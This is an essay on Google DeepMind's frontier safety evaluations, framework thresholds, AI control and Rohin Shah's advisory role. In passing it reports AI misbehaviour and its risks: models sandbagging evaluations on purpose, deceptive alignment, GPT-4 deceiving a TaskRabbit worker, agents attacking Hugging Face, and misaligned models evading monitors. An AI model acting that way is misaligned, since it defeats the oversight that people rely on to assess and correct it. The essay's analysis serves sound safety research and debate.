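| Harmful manipulation | More effective than methods without generative AI; no significant gain on earlier models | Below the alert threshold |
| Machine learning research | Better than Gemini 2.5 | Substantially below the alert threshold |
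| Misalignment (exploratory) | 3 of 11 situational awareness challenges; 1 of 4 stealth challenges | Below the critical levels |

The cyber result shows how much work it takes to judge harm from a score. DeepMind's staff studied more than ten of the most damaging cyberattacks of the previous 15 years. They divided each into seven phases, from reconnaissance to the attackers' final actions, and asked one or two experts what each phase had cost and how much of it AI could foreseeably automate. They used the challenges to estimate how much money a model would save an attacker.

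Suppose an attack costs $100,000, including $10,000 for reconnaissance and $60,000 for finding and exploiting a weakness. A model that does 90% of the reconnaissance and 10% of the exploitation saves the attacker $15,000. A model that does half of the exploitation and no reconnaissance saves $30,000. A middling score on the most expensive stage of an attack may therefore matter more than a high score on a cheaper stage.

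Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Google launched in March 2025, was one of the first two models to reach the cyber alert threshold. In February 2026 Google reported that Gemini 3.1 Pro was better at cyber tasks than Gemini 3 Pro but still between the alert threshold and the critical level, according to a model card passage reproduced by ConductAtlas, a site that analyses company policies. Because models first reached the alert threshold nearly a year earlier, reaching it no longer shows how close the danger is. The second set of challenges can still show this, because scores cannot fall below zero and any progress will be visible. But a challenge counts as solved only when a model completes it from start to finish, so scores can stay at zero and then rise quickly.

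To assess the risk from biological and chemical weapons, DeepMind gave the model multiple-choice and open-ended questions, and had experts try to extract help that went beyond what they could find on the web. The experts mostly found that the model saved time. Outside testers similarly concluded that, in chemistry and biology, Gemini 3 Pro might save time for people with technical training, but was of little use to others and sometimes made them do worse. DeepMind also considered preliminary results from a randomised trial in which novices did laboratory work with help from language models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, or with internet access alone. Such a trial tests the risk much more directly than a quiz, because practical laboratory skill is hard to learn from text.

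Google changed the threshold between models, though, by revising its framework to judge expected harm in the world rather than ability alone. Before the revision, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached the CBRN alert threshold, and for a while DeepMind could not rule out that it had reached the critical level. Under the revised framework, Gemini 3 Pro did not reach the alert threshold, even though it scored significantly better than Deep Think on one set of biology questions and about the same on a test of virology troubleshooting. The new standard may well be better. But a company that sets its own thresholds can also redefine them to avoid an alert, and outsiders would find it hard to tell that from a real improvement. The following April, Google added a tracked level for CBRN risks, which restores a lower threshold.

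The misalignment results rest on a 2025 argument by Phuong and colleagues that a model would need basic situational awareness and the stealth of a highly skilled human to do severe harm by sabotaging code, research or decisions. Gemini 3 Pro was not close to meeting that standard, but there were only four stealth challenges, and one more success would have doubled its score. DeepMind described this research as nascent and did not tie the results to any explicit rule about which risks it would accept.

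### What a test can miss

A model that fails a test may still be capable of the task. GPT-3 had been available for many months before researchers found that asking it to reason step by step made it considerably more capable. GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 likewise depended on the software around it. A company that had tested either model without this help would have underestimated it.

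Google DeepMind tries to allow for this by giving models tools and extra computing time during tests. It also assumes that outsiders may try much harder to draw out a dangerous ability than it did. It makes an exception for machine learning research, because it doesn't expect anyone to try significantly harder at that than Google does. It can also check whether its own research is speeding up, while nobody has a comparable way to watch for bioweapons.

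*ANCHOR* raises a different objection, that such evaluations test single capabilities in scenarios designed by researchers. Shevlane and colleagues had already named combinations of capabilities as the greatest danger. A model that fails a long hacking exercise on its own may still be dangerous if a skilled criminal takes over where it got stuck.

A misaligned model could also do badly on an evaluation on purpose. If it recognises a test of hacking ability and expects a high score to bring restrictions, it has a reason to score low. The test of situational awareness is the most vulnerable to this, because the most situationally aware models are the best able to fake a low score. Results from earlier models help, since a model that doesn't understand its situation can't plan such a deception. Researchers can also fine-tune a model on the dangerous task itself, which makes it harder for the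 model to hide its ability.

That remedy is risky because it leaves researchers with a more dangerous model than the one they started with. Shevlane and colleagues compared the more ambitious versions of this work to gain-of-function research, in which virologists make a virus more dangerous to study it. Ordinary tests can also do harm. When ARC tested GPT-4, the model sent deceptive messages to a worker on TaskRabbit, a website where people hire others for small jobs. Shevlane and colleagues warned that a badly managed test of whether a model can spread could let it spread. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were being tested on their hacking ability.

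The tests may also lose their value over time. If test questions end up in the training data, the model can pass without being any safer. Even a company that never trains on the tests will drop training methods whose models fail them and keep those whose models pass. Shevlane and colleagues feared that this selection could lead the whole field to favor methods that produce deceptively aligned models. Shah saw the same problem in using one lie detector both to train a model and to approve its release, but here the selection happens across many companies and years.

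Someone also has to act on the results of evaluations. In October 2024 Shah and colleagues accepted the criticism that the framework contained no commitments. They argued that the science was too young for commitments and that what counts is whether the work gets done. They also took pride in "setting the bar on transparency" about evaluations. Five months later, Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro without the safety report that usually accompanies a model. Critics told Fortune (2025) that this broke promises Google had made to the US government and at an international summit. Google may still have run the tests, but outsiders most need to see the results when a model reaches an alert threshold, and Google later named Gemini 2.5 Pro as one of the first models to do so.

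### Should the tests come before release?

By December 2025, Shah thought people in AI safety were putting too much emphasis on evaluations before deployment, at least as a protection against catastrophe. He told 80,000 Hours that the main drawback comes from launch schedules. A company wants to release a finished model as soon as it can, so if the tests have to happen between finishing the model and releasing it, their designers are under pressure to make them fast, even though more time would let them make better ones.

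Shah also thought the benefit was small. AI progress is reasonably continuous, so the previous model is a decent guide to the next one's abilities. If a model was below the alert threshold a month ago, and there is a good buffer between that threshold and real danger, its successor can't have become dangerous since. He said the Frontier Safety Framework had worked this way from the start. But if AI systems began to speed up AI research, the buffer could run out very quickly, and the company would have to test more often.

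His third reason is specific to misalignment. A misaligned model can do more damage inside the company, where it has many permissions and may be able to access its own weights, than in a customer's browser. Staff may have been using the model for weeks before a public launch, and a test just before the launch does not address the risk from that earlier use.

The last argument is the most convincing, and it is a reason to test earlier. Shevlane and colleagues had suggested in 2023 that internal use might need its own evaluation. They also proposed that regulators or industry standards set a minimum testing period to counter the pressure of launch schedules. A company would gain nothing by rushing under such a rule, but the companies Shah was describing don't face one.

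The argument from continuity depends on the quality of the buffer, and works best where scores rise steadily and the company knows roughly where the danger begins. The cyber tests only partly meet these conditions, since Gemini has been inside the buffer since 2025 and one of the two measures has stayed at zero. The argument is also weaker for models whose weights Google releases, such as Gemma. Google can restrict access to Gemini if it discovers a dangerous ability after launch, but it can't recall a model that people have downloaded, so the last test before release matters far more for these models.

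Version 3.1 of Google's framework requires a full assessment of a new frontier model before its first external deployment, except for low-risk releases such as those to a few trusted testers. Later versions of the model need another only if they have changed enough to undermine the case for accepting their risks. DeepMind ran its full set of CBRN tests on an earlier version of Gemini 3 Pro, then ran a limited number of extra tests on the final version. This approach assumes that the two versions have similar capabilities, but the gap between them is much smaller than the gap between two generations of models.

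Shah made an exception for tests of what a model is inclined to do. Abilities grow fairly predictably, but small changes in the last stages of training can have large effects on a model's behaviour, so good conduct in one model is little evidence about the next. He thought that if the case for releasing a model depends on its not being malicious, the company has to check this before deployment. Google already tests behaviour before every launch and, according to Shah, holds a model back if the results are bad enough. Those tests look for problems like help with writing suicide notes or incitement to violence, so a model hiding a dangerous goal could still pass them.

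## Work on Google's models and work on AGI safety

All of this research lowers the risk only if the company that trains a dangerous model uses it, so Shah expected to have most of his impact by advising a laboratory, probably DeepMind. He told Wiblin and Harris that if researchers had a technique with a proof-level guarantee, he would feel fairly good about getting everyone to use it, as long as it wasn't incredibly costly. But he expected a much messier situation, in which even full-time experts disagree about which problems to work on and which techniques work best.

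An adviser with the right practical knowledge also needs influence over how the company trains its model, so Shah was trying to reach a more senior position at DeepMind. He said that anyone taking this path should be the most technically competent person for the role, or at least better than whoever would otherwise have it. Throughout his career he had tried to keep an up-to-date answer to what a laboratory should do if it had to align a powerful system today. He admitted that he had not kept up well over the previous year or two. He would have considered this a much bigger failing if dangerous systems had been close, but he thought he still had time to catch up.

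### Outreach inside DeepMind

In March 2023 Shah split much of his time between leading the Alignment team and what he called outreach and internal engagement. He told Wiblin and Harris that the aim was to build alignment into how DeepMind thought about its core priorities. Some colleagues had seen the company mainly as a place to do interesting machine learning and had not thought much about AGI. Recent progress had made AGI feel much more real to them, and they had become a little more receptive to arguments about risk. Anxious colleagues also asked in the safety teams' chat channels what DeepMind was going to do.

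DeepMind used to survey its researchers about risks from AI, including what had changed their minds about safety. Shah recalled in December 2025 that, with perhaps one exception, everyone named some improvement in AI capabilities, such as GPT-4. So outreach probably helped less by persuading people than by giving them somewhere to go once a new model had worried them. But arguments may have mattered more than the researchers reported, since someone who has already heard why a capable model could be dangerous may react differently when one appears.

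The team's colleagues also had a commercial reason to listen. Shah said that making sure a model "does good things and not bad things" had become a bottleneck for useful products. DeepMind's models were already capable enough for many such products, but it was unclear whether the company could get them to use their capabilities the way people wanted. For example, a model may write excellent legal letters, but a law firm can't rely on it if it sometimes invents court cases. Shah saw growing interest in work on ethics, fairness, privacy and disinformation for the same reason.

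### From the interview to Gemini

In April 2023, a few weeks after Shah recorded the interview, Google announced that it was merging DeepMind with Google Brain to form Google DeepMind. In May it announced that the merged laboratory was training a new model, Gemini, and in December it released the first version. The March post does not mention Gemini. At that time the team's closest link to a product was Sparrow, a research project.

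In the autumn, responding to questions from the British government before the UK's AI Safety Summit, Google DeepMind (2023) described a dedicated Responsible Development and Innovation team. If a proposed model might pose risks, this team assessed the risks and benefits with the model's developers and updated the assessment during development. A council of senior leaders with rotating membership then used the assessment and test results to recommend whether to continue developing or deploying the model, and under what conditions.

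The company listed alignment, ethics, robustness and governance research among the areas whose teams contributed to this process. This shows that alignment researchers had a role in reviewing models, but not how much of their time it took. Shah similarly named his own two main tasks, but he did not say how many hours they took or speak for his team.

Google DeepMind's tests of language models already in use focused on fairness and harmful content. It was still developing tests for dangerous capabilities, such as a model's ability to copy itself and adapt without help. It thought current models were unlikely to need the new methods but wanted to be prepared.

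One proposal was to put each frontier model in a risk category before training, based on similar models, with some margin for error. Developers would check during training that the model was not performing much better than expected. They would then need an expert committee's approval to relax the safeguards for that category. Google published the first version of its Frontier Safety Framework about seven months later.

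### How the teams were organised later

The clearest account of how Google DeepMind divided this work dates from 2024 and may not describe the arrangement in 2023. By 2024 the researchers were called the AGI Safety and Alignment team. One part of the team did alignment research, and another, Frontier Safety, worked on dangerous capability evaluations and the Frontier Safety Framework. The team belonged to a larger organisation led by Anca Dragan. This organisation also included Gemini Safety, which handled safety training for the then-current Gemini models, and a group working on how to align AI with people who hold different values and viewpoints.

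The AGI team grew by 39% in 2023 and by a further 37% in the part of 2024 before the account appeared, reaching about 1.9 times its original size. A team member put its size at 30 to 50 people, depending on who was counted. If the growth figures apply across that range, the team had about 16 to 26 people at the start of 2023. This is substantial growth, but the figures don't show whether safety researchers became a larger share of the company's AI staff, which may also have grown.

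One reader thought the AGI team should spend much more of its time on safety methods that researchers can test on today's models, such as defences against users who try to bypass a model's safeguards. The reader argued that a company has unusual advantages in this work, including access to its models' internals and the systems around them. A team member replied that the company did a lot of this work, mostly in other teams, and that the AGI team also contributed.

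The team member thought most of the work needed to make current products safe had little to do with AGI safety, especially misalignment. If the AGI team did only this product work, the member guessed, its research would progress about ten times more slowly. Some practical work was still worthwhile because it could reveal problems that nobody would otherwise have thought of and give researchers experience in applying their methods, which they would eventually have to do anyway.

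The factor of ten is a guess, but the reason behind it is sound. A team could spend months teaching Gemini to refuse requests for self-harm instructions and still not know whether a future model was hiding a goal. However, the team member said there were no sharp boundaries between the groups, and that most projects in Gemini Safety and several in the AGI team aimed to produce methods that could be tested immediately.

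### From a research result to a safer model

The theory of change behind advising a laboratory has four links:

1. A research result holds for the model that matters.
2. Someone who understands the result recommends it to the people building that model.
3. Those people build it into the model's training or into the systems around the model.
4. As a result, the model is less likely to cause a catastrophe than it would otherwise have been.

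Suppose, with invented numbers, that researchers produce 100 results and 50 of them hold for the next model. Advisers recommend 40 of these, the company adopts 16, and 8 make the model safer than it would have been. If the company adopted twice as many recommendations, 16 would make the model safer, the same as if researchers had produced twice as many results. This is a good reason for a senior researcher to spend time on outreach.

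The links are not independent, though. A company most readily adopts methods that also improve its product, and it might have found many of those without an adviser. An inside adviser matters most for methods that protect against dangers customers can't see and that cost money or reduce performance, but these are the hardest to get adopted.

The first link has failed before at DeepMind, in the work on grokking and sparse autoencoders. Such failures are normal in research and do little harm if researchers notice them before a company relies on the method.

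Advice can also be wrong. Shah told Wiblin in December 2025 that, two or three years earlier, people had been keen on adding alignment research to pretraining data, hoping to make models better at helping with such research. By the time of the interview, he said, opinion had almost reversed, and people wanted to filter the material out. A model that has read many descriptions of malicious AI may be more likely to adopt that character after poor training or a badly chosen prompt. Detailed knowledge of the planned safeguards would also make them easier for an already misaligned model to evade. A company that had quickly followed the earlier advice would have had to undo the change.

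MONA, the training method that prevents cheating over several steps, shows how slowly a result can move through the third link. Its developers did not recommend it for the systems of early 2025, but by December Shah thought it plausible that companies should start using it. Companies had only really begun that year to train models on long series of actions, where the method helps.

Shah guessed that MONA would make existing models more capable. Ordinary reinforcement learning gives one score after many actions and must infer which of them led to it. With MONA, an overseer can reward a good set of tests and give the code that follows a low score. This requires much more human input, and Shah acknowledged that the paper had not tested whether the method improves performance in practice. If he is right, companies have a commercial reason to try MONA now. That reason may disappear once models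 have good ideas that their overseers can't recognise.

A hallucination detector is an example of research that got further. Sebastian Farquhar, a researcher on the AGI team, and outside collaborators used the consistency of a model's answers to predict which ones were false. If a model names a different city each time someone asks where a little-known scientist was born, it is probably making the answer up. The team presented this as a very simple form of cross-examination, and by 2024 other teams at Google were developing it further. But the method would not expose a model that tells the same lie consistently, so adopting it would do little against deceptive alignment.

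The final link can also fail because of what the company does with a safety improvement. A better monitor makes an AI agent safer if the agent's access stays the same, but the overall risk may rise if the company responds by letting the agent change the company's most sensitive software. Even if a method works as intended, Shah's other worries remain, such as authoritarian governments and wars between great powers. He set these aside when he explained his role as an adviser, because aligning a model doesn't determine who uses it or for what purpose.

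### Why implementation became the harder part

By late 2025 Shah thought the team mostly knew what to do and that the difficulty was doing it. He told Wiblin that Google has to produce a single set of weights for Gemini that satisfies perhaps a hundred constraints at once, such as following instructions, speaking many languages, responding quickly and behaving safely. A change meant to improve safety can unexpectedly make something unrelated worse.

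Suppose a safety change has a 1% chance of damaging each of 100 properties, independently of the others. The chance that it damages none of them is $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%. With three such changes, the chance falls to about 5%. Engineers can repair much of the damage, but each repair takes time and may cause new problems. This fits Shah's remark that the company can make only a few of the many possible safety improvements at a time.

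Shah advised safety researchers outside the companies to act as if a company didn't care about safety, although he thought Google DeepMind did. That meant explaining exactly what the company needs to do and why this won't harm anything else it wants from the model. He also wanted researchers to measure a method's practical drawbacks. If a safety check runs after the model has written its answer, for example, the user has to wait longer. A method that involves both the model's internals and the software around it may require several teams to coordinate. New training data, tests and monitors are usually easier to adopt.

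Filters outside the model are easier to change than its weights, so the company can use them to respond to problems it discovers after release. Shah said filters can't solve everything. They are most useful when someone can describe the harmful request or output, which is often possible with misuse but much harder with a model's hidden goal.

Shah considered AI control the most useful research the team had taken from outside, and he credited it to Redwood Research. Control means limiting the harm a model can do even if it is misaligned, for instance by having a weaker but trusted model check a stronger, untrusted one. Shah told Wiblin that Google DeepMind had always planned to monitor its systems, but that Redwood's framework helped it evaluate how well different arrangements worked. He expected the company to rely on control arguments in the medium term to show that misalignment does not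 make Gemini unsafe to use internally.

A lot of this is ordinary security engineering. Shah wanted AI agents to have separate identities from the employees they work for, and fewer permissions than those employees. An agent would have to request each permission it needed and give a reason, and that record could later serve as evidence if the agent had lied. At the time of the interview, Google DeepMind was hiring control engineers for its security team, not for Shah's team. The alignment researchers can recommend such a system, but other departments have to build and maintain it.

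Over the previous year or two, his own team had also come to need more people who were happy to build the obvious solution and get it into use, and fewer who wanted to find the ideal one and write a paper about it. Software engineering had become more important relative to machine learning research, although the team still needed good research judgement, especially to design tests that measure the right thing.

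### Advice without a veto

Shah's team cannot veto the training or release of a future AGI. This was the question listeners most often sent in for the second interview, and Shah said that the team's role is advisory. If Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, disagreed with its recommendation, Pichai's decision would stand. If Shah thought something was wrong with a model, he would tell Dragan, and if she agreed, she would pass on a recommendation not to launch it.

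Shah objected to the idea that safety staff and the company are adversaries and that the staff therefore need hard power. He saw his job as giving decision-makers the right information. That works well when the evidence is clear and everyone wants to avoid the same disaster, but less well when a valuable model is ready, a competitor has just released its own and the evidence of danger is ambiguous. Company leaders may then accept everything the team tells them and still be more willing to take the risk than the team is.

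Dragan began as head of safety and by December 2025 was jointly leading post-training for Gemini, the stage in which developers turn a pretrained model into a usable assistant. Shah's concerns therefore go to someone with real influence over how Google trains the model. But Dragan also shares responsibility for finishing it, so she is less independent of the launch than someone who works only on safety.

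A formal veto would not fully solve the problem, since a company that grants one can take it back. Shah similarly told Wiblin that he thought companies could get out of public safety commitments if they wanted to. He pointed to Anthropic, which had used strong language in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy and later weakened it. After the recording, Anthropic published a third version that mostly dropped the word "commitment". Still, a veto would make the safety team harder to ignore, because leaders would have to overrule or abolish an established procedure, whereas under the existing arrangement they only have to disagree with an adviser.

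There is some evidence that commercial pressure affects safety work at Google, such as the demand for fast tests before a launch and the release of Gemini 2.5 Pro without a safety report. Neither fact shows that leaders have launched a model against the AGI team's advice. Shah has not described such a case, but outsiders might not learn of one.

Staff have another source of influence, because AI companies compete hard for good researchers. In 2023 Shah told Wiblin and Harris that talented people could have a fairly big effect if they chose employers partly by how responsibly the companies behaved. But he warned that companies might improve their statements instead of their conduct. He wanted people outside the laboratories to work out which properties a responsible laboratory should have and how to verify them. He thought he would have a conflict of interest in proposing standards himself,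 since he might choose ones that DeepMind already met.

His preferred remedy in December 2025 was similar. He wanted independent auditors to have enough access to examine a company's practices in detail and publish their findings, redacted if necessary. He liked the comparison with bank supervision, in which well-paid specialists stay in constant contact with the banks they oversee. Such auditors could check whether a company had ignored its own safety staff, but they would still need a government or another powerful body to act on what they found.

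### Faster products and neglected research

Shah's remark about the product bottleneck also supports an objection to his work. If unreliable behaviour is what keeps useful products off the market, fixing it speeds their release. Those products bring in money for larger models and prompt competitors to respond quickly, so research meant to reduce the danger could bring it closer.

Companies would probably pay for much safety training anyway, since they need it to sell their models, and this reduces the credit that a safety researcher can claim for doing it. If someone else would have made a chatbot follow instructions a month later, the researcher has brought both the product and its safety benefits forward by only a month. The case for a separate AGI safety team is stronger for work that customers wouldn't miss, such as overseeing tasks that people can't check.

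Despite these drawbacks, working at Google gives researchers access to the strongest models. Shah told Wiblin and Harris that this is especially useful for scalable oversight and for red-teaming in which one AI system tests another. He also thought that trying to get today's strongest models to do what people want was a good way to test techniques meant for later systems. Access to the best models matters much less for interpretability and many kinds of red-teaming, which academics can do with smaller or openly available models. Working inside a company therefore helps with some of DeepMind's bets, but it doesn't justify doing all the research there.

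Urgent product work may also crowd out research on problems that no current model has. The separate Gemini Safety group partly protects the AGI team from this, because faults in current models are usually another group's responsibility. But the shift towards engineering that Shah described could still reduce the time for speculative research, depending on what the engineers build. Another filter for offensive jokes would not be long-term safety work, but a system that limits what a misaligned agent can do inside Google would be, even if the company needs it now.

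Shah's strategy also depends heavily on which company builds the first dangerous system. He told Wiblin and Harris that laboratories could not freely share the results of safety research on their largest models, because the results might reveal valuable secrets. Individual safety researchers at different companies did discuss how they would align an AGI. Later in 2023, Google DeepMind reported founding the Frontier Model Forum with Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, partly to identify good safety practices and share information. Such contacts can spread general methods but are less suited to sharing the detailed practical knowledge that Shah thought an adviser would need. If another company built the dangerous system first, much of what he had learned at DeepMind might therefore not reach it in time.
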